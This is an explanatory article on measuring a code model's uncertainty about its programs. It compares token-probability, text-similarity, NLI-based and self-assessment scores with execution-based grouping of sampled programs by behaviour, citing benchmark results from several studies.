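# Estimating a code model's uncertainty when many different programs do the same thing

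## What does it mean for a code model to be unsure, and when are two programs the same?

Uncertainty estimation for code generation is the study of how much to trust a program that a language model has written and nobody has checked. A language model is a neural network that continues a text piece by piece, and a code model is one that people use to turn a request in plain words into a program. The programs usually run, but they may not do what the request asked for, and failure rates differ widely between tasks. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) gave 1,711 problems to five models from 2024 and 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 91% of the Python problems, which came from programming contests, but only 45% of the database queries. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 56% and 29%, respectively. A wrong program can fail without any error message, so it would help to have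 a score that separates doubtful programs from sound ones before anyone relies on them.

Most methods for scoring a code model's uncertainty start by giving the model the same request several times and checking whether the answers agree. Deciding what counts as agreement is difficult. Ten programmers given the same small task will write ten different texts, and a model does much the same. Differences in the text are therefore weak evidence of uncertainty, so much of the research tries to compare what the programs do instead.

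### Sampling and entropy

A model writes in tokens, pieces of text that are often three or four characters long. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the request and everything written so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of these:

$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $s$ is the text and $s_i$ is its $i$-th token. The software around the model then picks a token. It can always take the most likely one (greedy decoding) or draw at random according to the probabilities. A program produced by random drawing is a *sample*. A setting called the temperature controls how random the drawing is. Lowering it concentrates the draws on the most likely tokens, and raising it spreads them out.

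The best temperature depends on the purpose. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested several on a small version of Codex, OpenAI's early code model. A temperature of 0.2 worked best when the model had one attempt at each problem. When it had a hundred attempts and only one needed to succeed, 0.8 worked best, because samples are more varied at higher temperatures. Measuring uncertainty by how much samples disagree involves the same trade-off. Near zero, the samples agree regardless of what the model has learned, and if the temperature is too high, they contain errors that the model would rarely make otherwise.

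The usual summary of how spread out a set of probabilities is goes by the name of entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when all $n$ outcomes are equally likely.

In this literature, saying that a model "knows" an answer means little more than that it puts most of its probability on that answer. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model trained on a lot of text about football puts most of its probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", it has no basis for choosing, so the probabilities are nearly flat and the word it produces is close to arbitrary. The method therefore samples the model repeatedly, since facts that the training data supported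 should recur, while invented ones should change from sample to sample. It was tested on 238 encyclopedia-style passages by GPT-3, in which human readers judged 73% of the sentences at least partly wrong. Comparing a passage with 20 further samples identified the false sentences considerably better than the model's own token probabilities did.

The link is imperfect, though, because some disagreement between answers is just noise from random sampling. The survey *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that models often answer inconsistently even when they can produce the right answer. It cites an experiment on school mathematics problems in which taking the most common of several answers, instead of a single one, raised accuracy by about 17.9%. So on many of those problems, the right answer was the most common one, but a single sample missed it.

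### Semantic entropy, as first devised for text

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) showed that the obvious way to turn samples into a score, taking the entropy over their texts, counts differences in wording as uncertainty about the answer. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over texts is 0.94 nats, the same as if the second answer were "Rome". Grouping the two Paris answers gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33 nats. The second figure is the more sensible measure because the model gives Paris a probability of 0.9, however the answer is worded.

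They named this quantity *semantic entropy*. Computing it takes three steps: draw a number of samples, group those that mean the same, and take the entropy over the groups,

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x)$$

where $p(c \mid x)$ adds up the probabilities of all the texts in group $c$. The middle step is the hard one. Kuhn and colleagues treat two answers as the same if each follows logically from the other in the context of the question, and they leave that judgement to a smaller model that other researchers had trained to say whether one sentence follows from another. Against 300 answers that they labelled by hand, it was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

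Grouping answers by meaning helped distinguish the questions the model got right from those it got wrong. When a model with 30 billion parameters answered each trivia question ten times, its answers had 3.89 distinct meanings on average for questions it got wrong and 1.89 for questions it got right. Kuhn and colleagues compare uncertainty scores by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a score ranks a random right answer as more certain than a random wrong one. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Semantic entropy reached 0.83 on the trivia questions and did best at an intermediate temperature of 0.5.

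A year later, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) reported a larger test in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy over texts. The paper also introduced a simpler "discrete" version that is important for code. Many commercial models do not provide token probabilities, so this version ignores them and uses the share of samples in each group. If six out of ten samples mean the same thing, their group gets probability 0.6. The discrete version performed about as well as the full one.

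Semantic entropy already has two weaknesses when applied to text. First, it isn't always clear whether two answers mean the same thing. When a model was asked when a British satellite broadcaster had launched its digital service, it sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The method counted these as different answers and so measured uncertainty where there was none. The second, more basic weakness is that semantic entropy detects only wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning that they change from one sample to the next. When the University of Oxford (2024) announced the work, Farquhar warned that "if an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that".

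### When two programs count as the same

Unlike for prose, "means the same" has an exact definition for code. Two programs $y$ and $y'$ are *functionally equivalent* if $f_y(i) = f_{y'}(i)$ for every valid input $i$, where $f_y$ is the function that program $y$ computes. Layout, variable names, choice of algorithm and speed make no difference, so a program that takes a second and one that takes an hour are equivalent if they return the same outputs.

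How similar two programs look is a poor guide to whether they behave the same. Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, asked two models for a function that reads passenger records and counts the passengers over 60. Three samples from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 went through the records in visibly different ways, but all three were correct and equivalent. Three samples from CodeGen, an older Salesforce model, were identical except for the character positions from which they read the age. All three were wrong, and no two behaved the same.

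Suppose a model is asked for a function that returns the median of a list of integers, taking the mean of the two middle values when the count is even. It produces ten samples, no two with the same text. Six are correct (behaviour A). Three sort the list but return the upper of the two middle values when the count is even (behaviour B). One doesn't sort the list but is otherwise correct (behaviour C).

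| Test input | A (6 samples) | B (3 samples) | C (1 sample) |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| [4, 1, 3, 2] | 2.5 | 3 | 2 |
| [1, 2, 3, 4] | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 |

Each column is an *execution signature*, which is the list of results, including any errors and timeouts, that a program produces on a fixed set of inputs. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) puts two programs in the same group if and only if their signatures match, and gives each group a probability equal to its share of the samples. A *behaviour group* is a set of samples that a method treats as equivalent, whatever criterion it uses.

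Counting distinct texts, the ten samples have ten equally likely outcomes and an entropy of ln 10 = 2.30 nats, the highest value that ten samples can give. Counting behaviours, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.90$$

The behaviour entropy would have been 0 if all ten samples had been right, and 2.30 if all ten had done different things. The text entropy would have been 2.30 either way, so only behaviour entropy distinguishes the two cases. But behaviour entropy does not depend on which group is right. It would still be 0.90 if six samples had returned the upper middle value and three had been right.

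The table also shows how much the grouping depends on the inputs. With [1, 2, 3, 4] as the only input, the program that doesn't sort is grouped with the correct ones. This is a *false merge*, a group containing programs that behave differently. The opposite error, separating programs that behave the same, is a *false split*.

Even a cleverer method could not, in general, avoid false merges altogether. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no algorithm can decide, for every program, any non-trivial question about what the program does (Rice's theorem). A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

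No algorithm can always tell whether two programs are equivalent, because it could then be used to solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program finishes on a given input. No algorithm can do that for all programs. To see the connection, suppose an equivalence checker existed and we wanted to know whether a program P finishes on some input. We could write a new program, T, that takes a list, runs P on that input, discards the result, and then returns the list's correct median. T is equivalent to a correct median program if P finishes, but not if P runs forever, because then T never returns anything. Checking whether T is equivalent to a correct median program would therefore tell us whether P finishes.

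Despite the theorem, particular pairs of programs are often easy to prove equivalent, and a single input with different outputs is enough to show that two deterministic programs differ. But no general procedure can confirm equivalence in every case, so researchers approximate. In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) run the sampled programs on a finite set of inputs for each problem. Sharma and David use a tool to search for an input that separates two programs, and if it finds none within ten seconds, they assume the programs are equivalent.

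### Why nobody simply checks the answer

All this would be unnecessary if we could reliably tell whether a program's output is right. Software engineers call anything that can do so an *oracle*, such as a reference program, a trusted set of tests or a person who knows what the output should be. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes the shortage of oracles as a bottleneck for the whole field of testing. According to the paper, a perfect oracle is unattainable in all but the most trivial cases, and when everything else fails, a person must inspect the outputs one by one.

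Test inputs are easier to obtain than test cases. A *test input* is only an input, such as the list [4, 1, 3, 2], and programs that generate test inputs have existed for decades. A *test case* also includes the expected output, here 2.5, which somebody has to know. Grouping programs by behaviour needs only test inputs, which explains much of its appeal.

People using a code model in everyday work almost never have an oracle. Someone who already had a correct median function would have little reason to ask for one, and Chen and colleagues observe that a person typing a request into an autocomplete tool supplies no tests with it. They drew 100 samples per problem from a version of Codex and compared ways of choosing one. Using the benchmark's own tests to choose solved 77.5% of the problems, while choosing the sample with the highest average token log-probability, which requires no tests, solved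 44.5%.

Even a benchmark's tests can pass incorrect programs. HumanEval, the set of 164 Python problems that Chen and colleagues wrote, has an average of 7.7 tests per problem. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added many more, and the measured success rate on a first attempt fell by as much as 23.1% with greedy decoding and 19.3% with random sampling. The programs were the same, so the drop came from errors that the original tests had missed. Any study that treats a program as correct because it passes the tests inherits some of this error.

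### Two sources of doubt

Samples may disagree because the model's knowledge is missing or mistaken (*epistemic* uncertainty) or because the task itself leaves the answer open, for instance when several answers are valid (*aleatoric* uncertainty). Sharma and David argue that only epistemic uncertainty helps predict whether an answer is correct. A better model can resolve epistemic uncertainty, but resolving aleatoric uncertainty takes a clearer request.

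The median request specifies what to do when the count is even, so the three programs that return the upper middle value are wrong, and the model's uncertainty is epistemic. If the request had said only "the median", the same ten samples, with the same entropy of 0.90, might have reflected a real choice between conventions. Entropy alone cannot distinguish these cases. Farquhar and colleagues do not try to separate them, and Wei and colleagues consider only tasks with one correct behaviour.

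There is a formula that splits entropy into two parts with these names, and it invites confusion. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters of one model, out of all those that training on the data $\mathcal{D}$ might have produced, and $Y$ for the answer, then

$$H[Y \mid x, \mathcal{D}] = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[Y \mid x, \theta]\big] + I(Y; \Theta \mid x, \mathcal{D})$$

The first term is the average spread within a single model, which Wei and colleagues label aleatoric. The second, the mutual information, measures how much different models disagree, and they label it epistemic. The spread in the median example therefore counts as aleatoric, because it occurs within one model, even though the request is clear. This classification can differ from Sharma and David's, which is based on the cause of the uncertainty rather than on whether it appears within one model or between models.

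### How researchers judge models and scores

The standard measure of a code model is *pass@1*, the probability that a single sample is right, which in practice means that it passes the benchmark's tests. The more general pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ samples is right. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing $n$ samples, counting the $c$ that pass, and averaging over all problems the quantity

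$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

For the median example, with six right out of ten, pass@1 is 0.6 and pass@2 is 0.87.

AUROC, by contrast, evaluates an uncertainty score using only the order in which the score ranks the answers. To compare two rankings of whole models, researchers use a *rank correlation*, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, ranked 16 models once by how often their programs failed the tests and once by how often their samples disagreed with one another. The rank correlation was at least 0.92.

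A score is *calibrated* if answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. AUROC does not measure this because it depends only on how the score ranks the answers. Halving every confidence would leave AUROC unchanged but ruin the calibration. Two common measures of calibration are the Brier score and the expected calibration error, and lower is better for both. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The expected calibration error groups answers into bands of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and success rate across the bands. Entropy in nats is not a probability, so it must be converted before these measures can be used. Bouchard and colleagues divide it by its largest possible value and subtract the result from 1, which turns the 0.90 nats of the median example into a confidence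 of 0.61.

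## Why do uncertainty measures made for ordinary text mislead on code?

The methods that need the least compute to score a program's uncertainty come from research on ordinary text. They use the model's token probabilities, compare the wording of several samples, or ask the model how sure it is, and none of them runs any code. On code, some overstate the model's uncertainty because they treat equivalent programs as different (false splits), and others understate it because they treat programs that behave differently as equivalent (false merges).

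Measures based on a program's text can understate a model's confidence even when only two programs are equivalent. Suppose a model writes a correct function with a `for` loop with probability 0.3 and an equivalent one with a `while` loop, also with probability 0.3, while many different wrong programs share the remaining 0.4. The model gives the right behaviour a probability of 0.6, but each correct text only 0.3. Exact match, the share of samples whose text is identical to the answer's, is also about 0.3. The problem is far worse in real programs. Ten harmless either-or choices, such as variable names or the order of two independent lines, allow 1,024 texts for one behaviour. If the model makes each choice evenly, every text has a probability below 0.1%, even when the model is certain what the program should do. Wei and colleagues point out that entropy over token sequences overestimates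 uncertainty for this reason.

Programs that behave differently can be falsely merged when they differ by only one token. *Code-MUE* (Ren, Xue et al., 2026) compares programs that find the largest number in a list with programs that find the smallest. The two can be identical except that one has `>` where the other has `<`. Their wording overlaps almost perfectly, and CodeBERT, a model that converts code into vectors, places them in the same tight cluster.

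Much of the evidence on how these errors affect real scores comes from a May 2026 comparison by Bouchard and colleagues. It used 1,711 problems, of which 1,055 were in Python, 386 in Java and 270 in SQL. For each problem, each of the five models wrote one answer with greedy decoding and ten more at temperature 1.0. The comparison measured how well the scores predicted whether the greedy answer was right.

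### Token probabilities

The probability of a whole program is a product of token probabilities, so it shrinks as the program gets longer. A program of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a total probability of only 0.13. The usual remedy is to take the geometric mean, called the length-normalised sequence probability:

$$\text{LNSP} = \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{L} p_j\Big)^{1/L}$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens and $p_j$ is the probability of the $j$-th. The example now scores 0.99, and a program ten times as long would score the same. But if one of the 200 tokens is a comparison operator to which the model gave a probability of only 0.5, the score falls only from 0.990 to 0.987. That operator decides whether the program works, but its probability barely affects the score because it is averaged with those of 199 other tokens, many of them brackets, keywords and repeated names.

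*Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024), an early study of calibration for code, found that average token probability is a poor guide to correctness. It tested GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2. On one task, completing single lines in real Python projects, only 52% of the completions with an average token probability above 90% passed the projects' tests. Yet Codex was well calibrated at predicting the next token, which is what it was trained to do. A token can be very likely to come next in code that people write and still be wrong for the program at hand.

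Spiess and colleagues corrected much of the miscalibration by fitting a curve from the raw scores to observed success rates, which cut the average expected calibration error from 0.32 to 0.03. This drop overstates how useful the scores became. If a score is uninformative, the fitted curve assigns every program the overall success rate, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate good programs from bad ones.

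One way to stop ordinary tokens from hiding the doubtful one is to use only the lowest token probability:

$$\text{MTP} = \min_j p_j$$

In the example, this score falls from 0.99 to 0.5. It would fall just as far if the model had split its probability between the variable names `total` and `result`, even though the choice of name doesn't change what the program does. If the model had written the wrong operator with a probability of 0.99, the score would stay at 0.99.

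Token entropy takes the alternatives into account as well as the token that the model chose. It is the entropy $H_j$ of the model's probabilities for all possible tokens at position $j$. Bouchard and colleagues calculate it over the $K$ most likely tokens only, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1, and turn it into a confidence between 0 and 1:

$$\text{TN}_j = 1 - \frac{H_j^{(K)}}{\ln K}$$

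They call this *token negentropy*. Taking its lowest value in the program was more useful than averaging it. Lowest token negentropy had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80 on the Python problems with all five models, while length-normalised probability dropped to 0.58 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was the best token-based score in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and language, and it needs only one answer from the model.

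Newer evidence is less encouraging. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) tested 17 scores on four open code models with seven or eight billion parameters, using HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short Python problems with extra tests. Even the best score for each model and benchmark had an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.70, and no score was consistently best. Wrong programs had almost the same token probabilities as right ones. On HumanEval+, CodeLlama's average token probability was 0.962 in programs that passed and 0.956 in programs that failed.

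On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 tasks that rely more heavily on software libraries, two of the four models had higher token probabilities when they were wrong. CodeLlama's average token probability was 0.956 in failing programs and 0.943 in passing ones. The gap was wider among the least probable tenth of tokens, which averaged 0.730 in failing programs and 0.602 in passing ones, so using only those tokens would have made the ranking worse.

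Differences in the scores and problems used may explain why the two studies disagree. None of Rathnasuriya and Yang's 17 scores is based on the single worst token, the approach that worked best for Bouchard and colleagues. Bouchard and colleagues' Java problems are translations of MBPP, the collection behind MBPP+, and on those the lowest token negentropy reached only 0.63 to 0.67. Their Python problems come from programming contests and range widely in difficulty, which may make it easier to predict which ones a model will fail.

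Rathnasuriya and Yang also computed six scores before the model had written any code, using only its first prediction after the request or the probabilities it gave the request's tokens. The best of these reached 0.70 for CodeLlama on HumanEval+, as high as any score computed from a finished program, although most of the six were between 0.52 and 0.62. This suggests that token scores partly reflect how hard or unfamiliar a request is, which doesn't reveal whether a particular program contains a mistake.

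Further training can also raise token probabilities without making them more informative. After OpenCoder was trained to follow instructions, the average token probability in its failing MBPP+ programs rose from 0.87 to 0.92, but the AUROC stayed close to 0.5. Averaging over more samples doesn't help either. Ren and colleagues averaged token log-probabilities over 100 samples per problem for seven models on four tasks, and the rank correlation between this score and correctness stayed within about 0.10 of zero.

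### Similarity between samples

Measures that compare samples need some way to say how alike two programs are. One is to use an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector) such that similar texts get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way. Bouchard and colleagues average it over the $m$ further samples $\tilde y_j$ and rescale the result to lie between 0 and 1:

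$$\text{NCS} = \frac12 + \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\big(V(y), V(\tilde y_j)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the greedy answer and $V$ is the embedding. CodeBLEU compares programs more explicitly. It is a weighted sum of four kinds of overlap:

$$\text{CodeBLEU} = \alpha B + \beta B_w + \gamma M_{\text{syntax}} + \delta M_{\text{data}}$$

$B$ is the proportion of short token sequences that the two programs share, and $B_w$ is the same proportion with more weight on the language's keywords. $M_{\text{syntax}}$ compares the programs' grammatical structure, and $M_{\text{data}}$ compares how values pass from one variable to another. The uncertainty score uses the average CodeBLEU between the answer and the samples.

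Changing `<` to `<=` hardly affects any of these terms. In a program of 100 tokens, it alters one token and at most four of the 97 four-token sequences. The grammatical structure stays the same shape, and values pass between the same variables. Rewriting a `for` loop as a `while` loop lowers all four terms far more, even if the program does the same thing.

Calibration results show that these measures can give confidences that are too high or too low. GPT-4o-mini got 21% of the SQL queries right, but embedding similarity had an expected calibration error of 0.76, which suggests that it scored the generated queries as similar and gave nearly all of them a confidence close to 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 91% of the Python problems right, but CodeBLEU had an expected calibration error of 0.47. With so few wrong answers, that error must come mainly from confidences that were much too low, because CodeBLEU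 scored mostly correct programs as different from one another.

Both measures were still fairly good at ranking. On Python, embedding similarity had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.80 and CodeBLEU 0.74 to 0.81. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on Java, CodeBLEU beat every other measure that Bouchard and colleagues tried. This is probably because when a model is very uncertain about how to solve a problem, the programs it writes differ by much more than one token. Large differences in text would then be a rough sign of wrong code, though they also include differences in style.

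Ren and colleagues found that uncertainty measures usually tracked correctness better when code samples were grouped by wording than by embedding, even though embeddings are meant to capture meaning more closely. They took 100 samples per problem from eight models on four tasks, grouped them by overlap in wording or by CodeBERT embedding, and calculated the entropy over the groups. Grouping by wording gave the stronger correlation with correctness in 27 of the 32 combinations of model and task.

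### Natural language inference

Semantic entropy was designed to ignore differences in wording, and for prose it largely does. Kuhn and colleagues grouped answers with a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The model was trained on pairs of ordinary sentences. Programs do not imply or contradict each other in the way sentences do, so it is unclear what the model's output means when it compares two programs.

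Foodeei, Fan and Jaggi (2025) noticed the problem in *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* when they used DeBERTa, an NLI model, to group programs that Llama 3.1 8B had written for HumanEval. The groups were inconsistent, and they suspected that DeBERTa was reacting to shared variable names and similar syntax. They did not measure how often it was wrong.

When Bouchard and colleagues used a DeBERTa model to group the programs, it put all 11 (the greedy answer and its ten samples) in a single group for more than 80% of the Python and SQL prompts. The entropy is then zero and the confidence is at its maximum, whether the programs are right, wrong or a mixture. On Java, the model occasionally formed two or three groups.

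A short calculation shows what this does to the AUROC. Suppose that 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones have all their samples in one group. Now pick one right and one wrong answer at random:

- In 64% of such pairs, both have an entropy of zero. This is a tie, which counts as half.
- In 16%, only the right answer has an entropy of zero, so the ranking is correct.
- In another 16%, only the wrong answer does, so the ranking is backwards.
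- In the last 4%, both entropies are above zero, and the score has a chance to tell the answers apart.

The AUROC must therefore lie between 0.48 and 0.52, however good the entropy is in the remaining 4%. With one exception, the measured values were close to this range. On Python, NLI-based semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.53 for four of the five models and 0.74 for the exception, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The AUROC was 0.48 to 0.56 on Java and 0.47 to 0.58 on SQL.

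The NLI model's output was not worthless, however. Bouchard and colleagues also tried a score that skips the grouping and averages the probability that the answer and a sample do not contradict each other:

$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(1 - \frac{c(y,\tilde y_j) + c(\tilde y_j, y)}{2}\Big)$$

where $c(a,b)$ is the NLI model's probability that $a$ contradicts $b$. This score reached 0.70 to 0.71 on Python and 0.67 to 0.79 on SQL. The model evidently assigned slightly different probabilities to different pairs, and sorting the programs into groups discarded those differences. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that it coped best with SQL because a query such as `SELECT height, weight FROM mytable` reads almost like an English sentence.

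The entropy formula did not cause the problem either. When Bouchard and colleagues kept the samples and replaced the NLI model with a language model that judges whether two programs are equivalent, AUROC rose by more than 0.30 for most models on Python and SQL.

### Asking the model

A different approach avoids comparing samples altogether and has the model assess its own answer. In the method called P(True), the model sees the request and its program and has to say whether the program is correct. The score is the probability that it assigns to the word "True":

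$$P(\text{True}) = p(\text{“True”} \mid x, y)$$

Stated confidence, also called verbalised confidence, needs no access to probabilities. Bouchard and colleagues had the model choose one of six phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and converted the choice into a number. This method doesn't group programs, so it can't split equivalent ones or merge different ones, but it depends on whether the model can recognise a mistake it has just made.

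P(True) sometimes worked well, scoring 0.83 on Python with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 0.82 on SQL with GPT-4o, the latter higher than any other measure for that model. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash on Java it scored 0.53, barely above chance. Stated confidence was even less reliable. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) also found only weak correlations between stated confidence and correctness on three small models. That paper, however, uses "P(True)" to mean the share of samples that pass the tests, not a model's self-assessment.

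The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the five models in Bouchard and colleagues' comparison.

| Measure | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised probability | 0.58–0.76 | 0.55–0.64 | 0.53–0.68 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.71–0.78 | 0.60–0.71 | 0.60–0.68 |
| Average token negentropy | 0.58–0.78 | 0.54–0.64 | 0.53–0.69 |
| Lowest token negentropy | 0.77–0.80 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.62–0.71 |
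| Embedding similarity | 0.72–0.80 | 0.61–0.65 | 0.67–0.73 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.74–0.81 | 0.66–0.69 | not available |
| NLI-based semantic entropy | 0.50–0.74 | 0.48–0.56 | 0.47–0.58 |
| P(True) | 0.75–0.83 | 0.53–0.69 | 0.65–0.82 |
| Stated confidence | 0.60–0.80 | 0.55–0.62 | 0.54–0.74 |

No measure in the table is good everywhere. Results often depend more on the language and benchmark than on the measure, so a threshold tuned on Python contest problems may be of little use for database queries. The SQL figures are the least certain because they come from only 270 problems.

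### Measures designed with code in mind

If text measures fail because they ignore how code works, measures that take it into account should be able to do better. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) proposes three such measures and a combination of them. It tests them on five open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters and four sets of Python problems: HumanEval, MBPP, and the introductory and interview-level parts of the APPS collection.

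The first measure addresses what the paper calls token fragility, meaning that one wrong token can break a program. An average over all tokens hides that token, but the single most uncertain token may be a harmless choice of name. The compromise is to average the $K$ highest token entropies in the program:

$$U_{\text{lex}} = \frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K} H_{(i)}$$

where $H_{(1)}$ is the highest entropy, $H_{(2)}$ the next, and so on. The experiments use $K = 5$, beyond which the results stopped improving. Averaged over the five models and four benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.56 for the mean entropy of all tokens, 0.58 for the single highest and 0.66 for the top five. The gain is clear, but the level is still modest and uneven. Top-five entropy averaged 0.73 for Qwen3-14B and 0.59 for DeepSeek-Coder-V2, and for the latter it fell below chance on HumanEval, to 0.47. Its main attraction is cost. On HumanEval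 with Qwen3-14B, it took 2.3 seconds per problem, against 7.1 seconds for sampling several programs and comparing their text.

Programs also contain comments, which do not affect what the code does. For Qwen3-14B, top-five entropy had an AUROC of 0.72 when computed over only the code and 0.38 when computed over only the comments. The second value is well below 0.5, which means that programs whose comments had higher entropy tended to be correct more often. Even so, including the comments gave a slightly higher AUROC (0.73) than leaving them out, and the paper offers no firm explanation.

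The second measure looks for disagreement about the method of solution. The model writes ten plans in plain language, each with six to ten numbered steps and no programming constructs, so that loop styles and variable names drop out. The uncertainty is one minus the average similarity between pairs of the $N$ plans $z_i$:

$$U_{\text{algo}} = 1 - \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\text{sim}(z_i, z_j)$$

Similarity here means overlap in wording between the best-matching steps, so a wrong plan can score as similar to a correct one. "Keep the larger value" and "keep the smaller value" differ by one word, just as the programs for the largest and smallest number differ by one symbol. On average, the measure had an AUROC of 0.67. A good plan contains most of what a model needs. On 100 MBPP problems, Qwen3-14B solved 98% when it received a plan derived from the reference solution, compared with 54% on MBPP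 without one. That result doesn't show that overlap in wording can detect a wrong plan.

The third measure, the share of tests written by the model itself that the program fails, averaged 0.75. Combining all three measures raised the average to 0.78, compared with 0.70 for the best text-derived baseline on each model. *Code Is More Than Text* describes the combination as the best or joint best in every setting, but in its detailed results another measure is ahead in nine of the 20 model-benchmark pairs. The combination had the highest average for each model, though for Qwen3-32B its lead over the tests alone was only 0.002.

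Most of the improvement comes from the tests, the only measure that runs the program. On MBPP with Qwen3-Coder-30B, leaving out the tests lowered the combined AUROC from 0.75 to 0.62, while leaving out either the plans or the token entropy lowered it by less than 0.01.

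## How can sampled programs be grouped by running them?

Running the samples avoids having to judge how alike two programs look. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Draw several programs from the model for the same request.
2. Produce a set of test inputs.
3. Run every program on every input in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage.
4. Record each program's execution signature.
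5. Put programs with identical signatures in the same behaviour group.

Running the sampled programs often takes little time. When Ren and colleagues drew 100 programs per problem and ran each on 20 inputs, the sampling took 52 seconds and the runs took less than a tenth of a second. On harder contest problems, the runs can take about as long as the sampling. The difficult parts are choosing the inputs and deciding when two results count as the same.

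### Where the test inputs come from

One option is to have a language model write the test inputs. In *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025) have GPT-4o write a comprehensive list of valid inputs, including edge cases, without the expected outputs. The model can fit the inputs to the request, but it may miss the same case in both the code and the inputs. For example, a model that fails to handle lists of even length when writing a median function may also leave them out of the inputs. Valentin and colleagues warn of a related bias, that a model's code may look better on inputs from the same model than on inputs from another.

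They use a fuzzer instead, a tool that makes new inputs by altering existing ones (the seeds). Their fuzzer changes values, shuffles lists and varies strings while preserving data types, and it turns a few of the benchmark's test inputs into 1,000 per problem. Outside a benchmark there may be no seeds, so a model has to supply them or the fuzzer has to find its own.

A third source of inputs is the data types alone. Ren and colleagues read the types from the function's first line and try values that often cause trouble, such as 0, −1, a very large integer, an empty list and a list with one element. These make up half of their inputs, and a model writes the other half to represent typical use. The median example shows why they need both, because all three behaviours give the same answer on a list with one element.

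Another method is to ask a model for inputs on which two particular programs behave differently. In *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs*, Allamanis and Yin (2025) show the model both programs, run the inputs it suggests, and let it try again after seeing the results. They compared generated programs with the reference solutions of a Python benchmark called LBPP. Among programs that had passed the benchmark's tests, the search found that 24% differed from the reference solution, or about 19% after allowing for differences that did not matter. Ordinary tests would have wrongly grouped all of these programs with the correct solution. Each attempt needs a call to a model, so Allamanis and Yin recommend the search only when tests that take less compute have found no difference.

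Adding inputs can make the grouping worse, because an invalid input can separate programs that behave the same on every valid one. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* describes a problem in which every digit of a number must be replaced by its largest digit, so that 523 becomes 555. Ten sampled programs agreed on nine of the ten inputs, but the other input contained a negative number, and two programs crashed on the minus sign. This difference probably doesn't matter, since the examples in the request are all positive, but it raised the entropy from 0 to 0.50.

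*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) chooses inputs based on the task description, so programs are less often put in separate groups because they differ on cases the description leaves undefined. Allamanis and Yin check inputs against the function's declared types and then ask a model to discard differences that don't matter, though the model sometimes discards important ones too.

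### When two results count as the same

Allamanis and Yin count all crashes as the same result, whereas Ren and colleagues count crashes as the same only if they raise the same type of error. Neither rule is always right. If the request doesn't mention empty lists, two programs that crash on them with different errors may be equally good, and separating them is a false split. If the request specifies which error to raise, treating all errors alike falsely merges programs that raise it with programs that raise a different one. Ren and colleagues put each program that cannot run because of a syntax error in its own group.

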